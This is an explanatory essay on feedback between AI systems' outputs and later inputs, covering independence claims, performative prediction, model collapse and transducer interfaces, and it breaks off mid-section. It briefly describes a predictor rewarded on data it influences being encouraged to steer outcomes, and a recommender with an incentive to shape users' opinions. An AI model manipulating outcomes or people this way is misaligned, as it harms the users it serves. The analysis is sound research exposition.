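# Can an AI system's inputs be treated as independent of its outputs?

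## Inputs, outputs and four kinds of independence

An AI system receives inputs and produces outputs. For example, a chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, and a robot reads its sensors and moves its arm. When the outputs affect the world, they can also affect the system's next inputs, creating a feedback loop. Engineers and theorists still often study the system by itself, as a function that turns a given stream of inputs into outputs. This assumes that the inputs are in some sense independent of the outputs. "Independent" can mean several things here, and an argument that establishes one kind of independence may not establish the others.

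### The loop

At each time step t, the system receives an input xₜ and then emits an output yₜ. Its policy is the rule for choosing yₜ, possibly with some randomness, based on everything it has received and emitted so far. The environment is everything outside the system that turns outputs into later inputs. It also follows a rule, which produces xₜ₊₁ from the inputs and outputs up to step t. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* uses the same setup, a black box acting in an environment, and calls the two together a "world". Feedback is the influence of the system's outputs on its own later inputs.

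An assistant that searches the web is a common example. Suppose a user asks for the best restaurant in San Francisco, one of the test questions that Axios reported in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). The question and the pages the assistant retrieves form x₁, and its answer, y₁, recommends a restaurant. Somebody pastes that answer into a blog article, the search engine indexes the article, and a week later another user asks the same question. The assistant retrieves the article, so x₂ contains its own words in what looks like a source. The blogger, the search engine and the readers are all part of the environment, and the loop can form without anyone intending it.

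Druck and Smith (2026) simulated such a loop in *RAG Collapse*. They turned a model's first answers into articles and gave it those articles as references in later rounds. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a wider loop, in which search systems retrieve text written by many language models. In that loop, an output can pass through other companies' products before it becomes an input again.

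### Modular analysis and its appeal

Modular analysis studies each part by itself and infers the behaviour of the whole from the parts. The *Agent Design Space* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines modularity as the degree to which a system can be divided into interacting modules that people can understand separately, and identifies reduced complexity as a benefit.

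Independence would reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a laboratory finds, over ten thousand prompts, that a language model rarely invents a source. If that result depends only on the model, it also applies to a search assistant, a customer-service line and a coding tool without a new study of each. With ten models and fifty products, studying each model and each product separately takes sixty investigations, while studying every pairing takes five hundred.

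Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, seek the same simplification in world models, the simulated environments in which developers train and test AI agents before release. One of their examples is a solar-powered Mars rover. A single model would have to track position, weather and battery charge together, whereas three coupled modules can each keep a small memory, and an engineer can inspect or replace each module separately. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) finds a similar advantage in products that join a language model to an engineered runtime, the surrounding program that carries out the model's commands. The split makes modular tools and governance possible but creates a bottleneck where the model and runtime meet.

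The laboratory's result carries over to use only if the model responds to an input as it did to the same input in the test, and the test covered the inputs that will occur in use. Feedback affects this coverage because the inputs in use depend partly on the model's earlier outputs. Boyd and colleagues restrict their results to networks without feedback and describe extending them to networks with feedback as an open challenge.

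### The four claims

Someone who says that a system's inputs are independent of its outputs may be making any of these claims:

1. No feedback: outputs do not influence later inputs. Had the system emitted something else at step t, every later input would have had the same probabilities.
2. No extra information: past outputs carry no information about future inputs beyond what past inputs already carry.
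3. Fixed environment: the environment's rule for producing inputs is the same whatever policy the system runs.
4. Fixed policy: the policy is the same whatever rule the environment follows.

Claim (2) has an exact form. For every step t,

Pr(xₜ₊₁ | x₁,…,xₜ, y₁,…,yₜ) = Pr(xₜ₊₁ | x₁,…,xₜ).

A forecaster who has seen all the inputs so far gains nothing by also seeing the outputs. Boyd and colleagues write the condition from the other end, with the future inputs among the givens:

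Pr(y₁,…,yₜ | x₁,…,xₜ, xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂,…) = Pr(y₁,…,yₜ | x₁,…,xₜ).

The two forms are equivalent. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the second form says that past outputs do not help to forecast the whole run of future inputs, and one can build that run a step at a time by applying the first form at each step. Econometricians know the condition as the absence of Granger causality from y to x. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, measure departures from it with the sum

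I(y → x) = Σₜ I(y₁,…,yₜ ; xₜ₊₁ | x₁,…,xₜ),

where each term is the information, in bits, that the outputs so far add about the next input once the earlier inputs are known. The sum is zero exactly when claim (2) holds.

### Observing and intervening

Claim (2) is about what an observer can predict from a record, while claim (1) is about what would happen if somebody changed an output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two by writing Pr(x | y) for the probability of x among the cases where y happened to take a certain value, and Pr(x | do(y)) for the probability of x when someone sets y to that value from outside and leaves every other mechanism alone.

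Tsur and colleagues give a pair of sequences that shows why the difference matters. The inputs are fair coin flips, and each output equals the next input. In a record of n steps, the outputs therefore carry n − 1 bits of information about the inputs that follow them, so claim (2) fails to the greatest possible extent. Two different mechanisms could have produced this record. In the first, the system tosses the coin and outputs the result, which the environment sends back as the next input. In the second, a hidden source tosses the coin, sends the result to the system through a channel that the record omits, and delivers the same result as an input one step later. An experimenter can tell them apart by forcing an output to be heads. The next input will then always be heads if the system tosses the coin, but only half the time if the hidden source does.

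A hidden source is a shared cause of an output and a later input, and it can make claim (2) false while claim (1) remains true. This can easily happen with search assistants. Suppose an assistant's training text included astronomers' eclipse tables. On Monday it mentions a coming eclipse, although none of its inputs so far have mentioned it. On Tuesday a search returns a newspaper article about the same eclipse. Monday's answer helps to predict Tuesday's page, but deleting the answer would not have changed the page, because the journalist worked from the tables. If the tables are added to the record, the answer no longer helps to predict the page. So whether claim (2) is true, unlike claim (1), depends on what we choose to record. Tsur and colleagues make this point about Granger causality in general.

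Conversely, claim (2) can hold even when feedback is strong. If the policy contains no randomness, the inputs so far determine every output. The outputs then add nothing to a record that already holds the inputs, so the formula is satisfied even if the assistant's own articles fill the web. Boyd and colleagues write that the relation need not hold once there is feedback, which is weaker than saying that it must fail.

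Intervention can also work on the input side, and this is what a test on fixed inputs does. The tester chooses x₁,…,xₙ and watches the outputs. If no hidden cause acts on both inputs and outputs, the probabilities in such a test are

Pr(y₁,…,yₙ | do(x₁,…,xₙ)) = Πₜ Pr(yₜ | x₁,…,xₜ, y₁,…,yₜ₋₁),

so that each output depends only on what came before it. The observed probability Pr(y₁,…,yₙ | x₁,…,xₙ) is a different quantity, because it conditions every output on the entire input sequence, including inputs that arrived afterwards and may be consequences of that output. Dividing the observed probability by the test probability cancels the policy and leaves

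Πₜ Pr(xₜ₊₁ | x₁,…,xₜ, y₁,…,yₜ) / Pr(xₜ₊₁ | x₁,…,xₜ),

which is the left side of claim (2) over its right side, step by step. The average logarithm of this ratio is I(y → x). The same number therefore measures how far claim (2) fails and how far, on average, observing a given input sequence differs from imposing it.

For example, suppose the system emits heads or tails at random as y₁, and the environment returns the result as x₂. In the record, whenever x₂ is heads, y₁ is also heads. But a tester who sets x₂ to heads learns nothing about y₁, which still had a probability of one half of being heads. The gap between the two cases is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit.

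### Dependence between the rules

Claims (1) and (2) concern the values that x and y take during a run, while claims (3) and (4) concern the rules that generate those values. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. Its causal diagrams have one node for each variable and another for the mechanism that sets it, and an arrow may run from one mechanism to another.

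Claim (3) still holds under ordinary feedback. A search engine that indexes whatever text appears follows the same rule for every assistant, so two assistants receive different pages only because they wrote different things. Claim (3) fails when the environment responds to the policy itself, as it does when a predictor reads the policy. For example, a publisher could obtain a copy of the assistant, run it on the questions that users are likely to ask, and fit a website to the answers before the first user arrives. If nothing the assistant later writes reaches the web, there is no feedback and claim (1) holds. But the publisher would have written different pages for a different assistant, so claim (3) fails.

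Claim (4) fails when the system is trained. In Kenton and colleagues' smallest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will choose left. The change in the environment's rule has therefore changed the mouse's policy.

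Whether claim (4) holds depends on when the change happens. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Kenton and colleagues treat a trained AI policy the same way. The training process adapts to changes, but the policy does not once its developers freeze it. They therefore distinguish interventions made before the policy is chosen, to which it can adapt, from those made afterwards. A search assistant with frozen weights satisfies claim (4) for any change to the web after its release, but may well violate it for changes during training.

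The dependence can be hard to spot. For example, a recommender system might pick content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Everitt and colleagues argued that such a system has no incentive to shape the user's opinions, because its score comes from the model and not from the person. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the system's policy. A diagram that shows only the values looks the same whether or not the model was fitted this way.

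Much work on causality assumes a principle of independent mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. Claims (3) and (4) apply the first half of that principle to the environment's rule and the policy. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, so the principle fails for agents.

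### Where the views divide

The main views on independence differ in which claims they take to hold.

| View | (1) No feedback | (2) No extra information | (3) Fixed environment | (4) Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are given | holds | holds | holds | holds during a test |
| System and environment are separable despite feedback | fails | can fail | holds | holds |
| The environment depends on the policy | can fail | can fail | fails | left open |
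| System and environment are one | fails | can fail | fails | fails |
| Designers can make inputs independent | made to hold | made to hold | left open | left open |

Only the view that inputs are given requires that outputs actually have no effect on later inputs. People who would analyse the two sides separately accept that this feedback exists. They describe each side by its interface, which is the probabilities of its outputs for each input sequence it might receive. They need each interface to stay the same when the other side changes, as claims (3) and (4) say.

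AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, shows that this second position is compatible with extensive feedback from outputs to inputs. In AIXI, every observation may depend on all the agent's earlier actions, so claim (1) fails from the first step. Yet the environment is a program whose rule doesn't depend on who is acting, and AIXI is a single policy, defined once by averaging over all computable environments. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* and compare them to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller.

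They object to that separation. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it or trustworthy predictions of what it will do. If two copies run the same code on the same experiences, it is unclear whether the agent controls one output or both, and therefore which events in the world are y and which are the environment's response. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) considers the whole loop for a more practical reason. An agent's cycle of sensing, acting and adapting feeds into further loops with people, other agents and the environment, and the resulting system can behave fundamentally differently from the agent alone.

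## The case for treating inputs as given

Treating inputs as given means assuming that they come from a fixed source, unaffected by the system's outputs. Most machine learning relies on this assumption, and for many systems it is true or nearly true. A storm forecast may keep people off a beach, but it doesn't affect the storm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 publications, describes feedback loops as common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less so in weather prediction.

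### Independent samples

The assumption gives a tester strong guarantees at little cost. Suppose the tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D, runs a fixed system on each, and finds that a fraction q of the outputs are wrong. Let p be the error rate over the whole of D. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory,

Pr(|q − p| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With ten thousand prompts, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. Learning theory extends this bound to systems that a developer picks because they did well on the sample. If the developer picks from K candidates, the bound becomes K times larger. Even with a million candidates, the chance of being off by more than four percentage points is below one in a million. Neither bound depends on how the system works, so both hold for a neural network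 that nobody fully understands.

The bounds carry over to use only if the inputs in use also come from D, but a small departure from D changes the error rate only slightly. Let d be the total variation distance between D and the distribution in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any one event. Receiving an input that the system gets wrong is one such event, so the error rate in use lies within d of the rate on D. If feedback alters one input in a hundred, d is at most 0.01 and the error rate moves by at most one percentage point. Someone who treats inputs as given therefore needs to show only that d is small, not that there is no feedback.

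### Small, scattered and slow effects

One reason to expect a small d is that most systems have little influence. A small lender that turns down an applicant hardly changes a city's finances. Fybish and Susnjak describe a measure of this influence called "performative power", the extent to which a firm can change people's behaviour. Many of a system's inputs also have causes that its outputs cannot affect. For example, people ask a chatbot about tax because a deadline is near, regardless of what it told them last year.

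Having many users can also help justify treating inputs as given. Suppose the system's outputs shift some numerical feature of each user's next input, and that these shifts are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s. The average shift over N users then has mean m and standard deviation s/√N, which is s/1000 for a million users. If some people react one way and others the opposite way, m is close to zero and the average input barely changes, although the inputs become more varied. But adding users does not reduce m. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert. The navigation system shows them all the same fast road, which jams when they all take it, and more drivers make the jam worse.

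Feedback can also be delayed. If an output takes at least k steps to affect an input, a run of k steps contains no feedback, and claim (1) holds exactly within it. The restaurant recommendation in the earlier example took a week to come back as a search result, whereas the exchange that produced it lasted seconds. This argument doesn't cover a long conversation, because the user's second message responds to the first answer. For systems that run for years, slow effects give the developer time to test again. If the input distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day in total variation, a developer who repeats the test every ten days always has results from a distribution within 0.01 of the current one.

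Ignoring feedback is safe if no output can affect later inputs during the period the test result will cover. It is also safe if feedback shifts the input distribution by less than the tolerable error, and the shift stays that small as the cycle repeats. The second condition is harder to check because the shifts may die out or build up. A one per cent shift in the inputs changes the outputs, especially if the developer retrains the system on the new data, and the changed outputs shift the inputs again.

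### Performative prediction

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt worked out a condition for treating inputs as given. They studied performative prediction, in which predictions change the distribution of what they predict. In each time step, a developer deploys a model, collects data and retrains. The input x is a data record, such as a loan applicant's finances and whether the applicant later defaulted. The outputs y are the model's predictions, and the parameters θ are the numbers that determine them. A high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit the model.

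The theory needs these quantities:

- D(θ) is the distribution of records after the developer deploys the model with parameters θ. It covers reactions to the predictions and reactions to the model itself, without separating them.
- ℓ(x; θ) is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on record x.
- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. For any two models, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. The left side is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
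- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in θ. A loss with γ > 0 is "strongly convex": it rises from its minimum at least as fast as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².
- β measures smoothness. The gradient of the loss, which is its slope in θ, changes by at most β times the change in x. The same limit applies to changes in θ.

Retraining replaces the deployed θₜ with the model that would have done best on the data θₜ produced. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the φ that minimises the average of ℓ(x; φ) over x drawn from D(θ). Perdomo and his co-authors proved that this process converges to a single model from any starting point if

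ε < γ/β.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, and their retrained successors, G(θ) and G(θ′). Consider the gradient of the average loss at G(θ′). On the data from D(θ′) it is zero, because G(θ′) minimises the loss there. On the data from D(θ) the minimum is at G(θ) instead, and strong convexity makes the gradient at G(θ′) at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Only the data differ between these two gradients. By smoothness, they can differ by at most β times the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Therefore

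‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below one, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that repeated retraining converges to that model geometrically.

### A mean that moves

Suppose a forecaster publishes a number θ as its prediction of an average, and the publication shifts the true average to μ + εθ. With the loss ½(x − θ)², both γ and β equal one, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining sets the next forecast to the average just observed, θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. This rule leaves only μ/(1 − ε) unchanged. Starting from θ₀ = 0 with μ = 1, the forecasts are as follows.

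| ε | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.111 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.439 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.125 | none |

At ε = 1.5, retraining leaves a forecast of −2 unchanged but moves any other forecast further from −2. At ε = 1, retraining changes every forecast, raising it by one each round.

The condition ε < γ/β guarantees that retraining converges, but not that feedback is small enough to ignore. A developer who measured the average before publishing anything would have found 1. That is about ten per cent too low at ε = 0.1, but too low by a factor of ten at ε = 0.9, where retraining still converges. The small-effect argument therefore needs ε to be far below γ/β.

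### Stable and optimal models

Retraining settles on a performatively stable model, meaning one that has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer can check stability by looking at one model and its data, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce.

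In the forecasting example, retraining leads to the optimal forecast, but a small change to the example can prevent this. Let μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and suppose that a higher forecast also makes the data more variable, with standard deviation θ/2. Retraining depends only on the average, so it still leads to a forecast of 2, which is right on average and has an expected squared error of 1. The optimal forecast is 1, which produces an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This forecast is biased, but its error is lower because it makes the data less variable. Rewarding a predictor for low loss on the data it influences would therefore encourage it to steer outcomes in this way.

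Stability can also be harmful. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and because the recorded death matches the prediction, retraining would not correct the model. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

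### Beyond the convergence condition

Above the threshold, replacing retraining with another method is unlikely to remove the difficulty. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a stable model when εβ/γ is only slightly above one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which they think is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with θ. One can solve the forecasting example by hand because it has only one parameter, but the general problem has many, each with a limited range.

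Sometimes no ε exists, because the data change abruptly. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite measurements from Wisconsin that show a jump in graduation at the cutoff. They also recall a simple case in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

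Farina and Perdomo's solution is to let the developer pick at random from a collection of models. The collection is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the collection produced. They prove that many standard learning algorithms generate a stable collection whatever D(θ) is. One of these algorithms retrains on all the data so far. In the jumping example, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on, approaching ½, which is the best constant forecast for outcomes that are half zeros and half ones. The oscillation dies out, although each forecast is still off by about one half. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami had already found, in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems.

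Penalising large predictions can also stabilise strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same recursion as in the forecasting example, but with a prediction for each item instead of a single number. Adding a penalty δθ² to the squared error (x − θ)² changes the update to θₜ₊₁ = (μ + εθₜ)/(1 + δ), which converges whenever |ε| < 1 + δ. With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and δ = 1, the forecast now settles at 2. But publishing 2 makes the true average 4, so the forecast is half of what it should be. Hardt accepts this error and argues that the ranking of items is preserved. The ranking is enough for a video platform choosing what to show first, but a bank setting interest rates needs accurate numbers. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) also secures convergence with a parameter that the user sets. Penalties like Hardt's are a form of regularisation, and Anagnostides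 and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful solutions.

The argument from small effects gets more direct support from Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*. They let a share α of the data come from sources that the model cannot influence. The convergence condition then relaxes to

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

If half the data come from outside, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity, and the forecasting example converges even at ε = 1.5. But the outside sources may drift for reasons unrelated to the model, and retraining then has to keep up with those changes.

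Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the forecasting example, three successive forecasts of 0, 1 and 1.5 are enough. Dividing the second change by the first gives ε = 0.5, and the formula μ/(1 − ε) then gives the stable forecast without further retraining. A developer who believes feedback is weak can check this with two rounds of retraining. The calculation fails if the environment is also changing on its own, because the ratio then combines both kinds of change.

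Such a check can also mislead when several systems share an environment. Suppose each of two forecasters shifts the average it is predicting by 0.3 times its own forecast and 0.8 times the other's. Either one would converge easily if it retrained alone. When both retrain together, each round multiplies the sum of their forecasts by 1.1 and adds a constant, so the forecasts diverge. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) derives a general condition for convergence when many systems retrain at once. The condition depends on the whole matrix of mutual effects, so no single company can establish from its own data that it holds.

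### Model-written text as training data

Language models are a real test of the argument that slow and weak effects are harmless. People publish model-written text, and developers collect it to train later models. The effect can be slow because months may pass between generations of models, and weak because model-written text is only part of what developers collect.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on model-generated text causes lasting damage, which they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it 37 per cent of the time. A model trained on that sample has no evidence that the phrase exists, and models trained on its output cannot recover it. Limits on what a model can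 represent and flaws in the training procedure add further errors. Later generations can produce text with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting the original text and began to produce sequences the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random ten per cent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

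The forecasting example shows why discarding the original data matters so much. A model that learns only from its predecessor's output has μ = 0 and ε = 1, so nothing corrects its errors. Each generation inherits the previous errors and adds its own sampling error. Longer gaps between generations don't reduce the damage, because it depends on the number of generations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually keep old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, and had each model write a new set of stories to train the next. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals. The larger size of the accumulated datasets explains only part of this difference,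 because performance still declined, though more slowly, when models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories.

They also proved the difference for linear regression. Let C be the expected squared error of the first model. After n generations the error is

- nC if each new dataset replaces the last,
- C(1 + ¼ + ⅑ + … + 1/n²) if the datasets accumulate.

When datasets accumulate, the noise introduced in generation i enters a pool that already holds i − 1 earlier datasets. Its weight is therefore 1/i, and its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i². The sum of these factors never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred generations, the squared error is about 1.63C with accumulation, compared with 100C with replacement.

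The dispute that followed was partly about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They note that error in the OPT-125m experiment levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model, which counts as collapse under only some of these definitions. They also think it unrealistic that developers would delete all real data. There is less disagreement about what would happen if developers did so. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone.

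The open question is how much real data is enough. Hardt calculates that if a fixed share of each new training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the latest model, the remaining error shrinks by the same factor every generation. With ten per cent fresh data, it halves in about seven generations. If developers instead add the same mixture to a pool and never delete anything, the error still goes to zero, but ever more slowly, because the pool keeps old errors even as it dilutes new ones. Each halving requires the total number of generations to grow about a thousandfold, so the error left after ten generations halves only after about ten thousand.

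*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) is less optimistic, and reports that small, fixed proportions of real data do not appear to be enough to prevent collapse. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data in each round, so it omits sampling error. If we add sampling error to the forecasting example, and a share λ of the data comes from the previous model, each generation multiplies the old squared error by λ² and adds a new error C. The total settles at C/(1 − λ²), which is about five times C with ten per cent fresh data and about fifty times C with one per cent. The error stays finite, but a developer might well call the second case a collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a stricter result, that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The comparison is with a model trained on clean data, which would have continued to improve.

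Other results suggest that the share of real data matters less than where the data come from and how the model learns. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output. A model in such a network can learn entirely from synthetic data and still avoid collapse, as long as no chain of training data connects it to a model that lacks a stable source.

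Accumulating data does not remove every harm. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with generated faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and later images no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this loss of rare material as the real threat. A small total variation distance does not rule it out, because a kind of text that makes up one part in a thousand of the data can vanish while the distribution shifts by only 0.001.

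## The case for analysing system and environment separately despite feedback

Modular analysis can still be possible when feedback is too strong to ignore. A navigation app and the traffic it directs continually affect each other. But the app's code determines how it responds to a traffic report, drivers' habits determine how they respond to a suggested route, and changing the code need not change the habits, or vice versa. If the rule for how each side responds doesn't depend on the other side's rule, as claims (3) and (4) require, an engineer could study each side alone and calculate what the two will do together.

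### Interfaces and transducers

We should measure the interface of each side. The system's interface is S(y₁,…,yₙ | x₁,…,xₙ), the probability that it emits these outputs when fed these inputs, for every length n. The environment's interface is E(x₁,…,xₙ | y₁,…,yₙ₋₁), the probability that it delivers these inputs when given these outputs. The environment delivers x₁ before it receives any output, so E is conditioned on only n − 1 outputs.

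Boyd and colleagues call an interface causal if later inputs cannot influence earlier outputs. For example, the probabilities of the first three outputs cannot depend on the fourth input. Any machine that runs forwards in time meets this condition.

An interface describes behaviour from the outside, and a transducer is a machine that could produce that behaviour. It has a memory, whose state at step t is rₜ. On receiving xₜ, it emits yₜ and moves to memory state rₜ₊₁ with probability T(yₜ, rₜ₊₁ | xₜ, rₜ). Multiplying these probabilities along a run, and adding up over every path the memory could have taken, gives the interface:

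S(y₁,…,yₙ | x₁,…,xₙ) = Σ Pr(r₁) Πₜ T(yₜ, rₜ₊₁ | xₜ, rₜ).

A device that lights up whenever an input repeats the previous one needs to remember only one symbol. Another device could do the same by storing every input and looking up the latest. The two have the same interface, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding them inputs. In a chatbot, the memory is the conversation so far, and the network's weights are part of the rule T.

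Boyd and colleagues prove that every causal interface has a transducer that produces it. Their construction is the wasteful device just described, which stores the whole history in memory and looks up the probability of each next output given that history. Conversely, a transducer cannot use an input it has not yet received, so its interface is always causal. Modelling a system as a transducer therefore excludes no possible behaviour, as long as the memory can be large enough.

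### The product formula

Now connect the two sides. Let the environment be a transducer too, with memory states sₜ and a rule V(xₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁ | yₜ, sₜ). A complete run, including both memories, has probability

Pr(r₁) Pr(x₁, s₁) × Πₜ T(yₜ, rₜ₊₁ | xₜ, rₜ) × Πₜ V(xₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁ | yₜ, sₜ),

where the first product runs from step 1 to n and the second from 1 to n − 1. To find the probability of the inputs and outputs alone, add this up over all possible memory states. The system's memory appears only in Pr(r₁) and the T factors, and the environment's memory only in Pr(x₁, s₁) and the V factors. The sum therefore splits into two separate sums, one for each interface:

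Pr(x₁,…,xₙ, y₁,…,yₙ) = S(y₁,…,yₙ | x₁,…,xₙ) × E(x₁,…,xₙ | y₁,…,yₙ₋₁).

This is the product formula, and it makes modular analysis possible. In the earlier example of ten language models and fifty products, a laboratory could measure sixty interfaces and multiply the results to obtain the behaviour of all five hundred pairings, however strong the feedback in each.

The derivation assumes that nothing links the two memories except the inputs and outputs that pass between them. The eclipse example violates this assumption. The astronomers' tables had shaped both the assistant's weights and the journalist's plans before the first question arrived, so r₁ and s₁ had a common cause. Their joint probability is therefore not Pr(r₁) × Pr(s₁), and the sum no longer splits.

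Boyd and colleagues take the formula from *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to define how an agent and an environment behave together. Fiderer and colleagues also require both memories to be finite, so the whole loop is a Markov chain with finitely many states. This guarantees that long-run averages exist, including the fraction of wrong answers a developer might want to know.

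Fiderer and colleagues' main result also shows a limit of analysing agent and environment separately. They study how fast an agent can extract energy from its environment, and compare an agent in a feedback loop with one that reads symbols from a prepared tape, which its outputs cannot affect. Earlier work had shown that an efficient agent must predict the tape. In a loop, they find, agents that remember everything useful for prediction are generally inefficient, and this holds for any finite limit on memory. The agent's rule and the environment's rule are separate in both settings, yet the best design for inputs the agent cannot affect can be a poor design for a loop.

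### Why this is not Bayes' rule

The product formula looks like a mistake because it multiplies two conditional probabilities, which usually does not give a joint probability. The chain rule of probability has only one conditional probability on the right: Pr(x, y) = Pr(y | x) × Pr(x).

Suppose a system tosses a fair coin and outputs the result as y₁, and the environment then returns an input x₂ that matches y₁ with probability 0.9. The probability that both are heads is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In a record of many trials, x₂ is heads in 90 per cent of the cases where y₁ was heads, and y₁ was heads in 90 per cent of the cases where x₂ is heads. Multiplying these two observed conditional probabilities gives 0.81. The products for all four possible outcomes add up to 1.64 rather than one, so they cannot be the probabilities of those outcomes.

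Interfaces give the right answer because neither interface's probabilities depend on later events. The system emits y₁ before x₂ exists, so its interface gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever x₂ a tester supplies afterwards. The environment's interface gives 0.9, and the product is 0.45.

The same pattern holds for longer runs. Applied one step at a time, the chain rule gives

Pr(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = Pr(x₁) Pr(y₁ | x₁) Pr(x₂ | x₁, y₁) Pr(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂).

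The second and fourth factors form S, and the first and third form E. This regrouping works for any two sequences, even when a hidden cause links them. The transducer derivation adds the claim that S describes only the system and E only the environment. The y factors would therefore be the same if the system were connected to a different environment or fed a prepared sequence. Algebra alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the world.

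### A system that seems to see ahead

The difference between an interface and an observed probability grows with the length of the run. For example, suppose the system outputs a fair coin toss at every step and ignores all its inputs, while each next input copies the last output with probability 0.9. The system's interface is then as simple as possible, because every sequence of n outputs has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the inputs.

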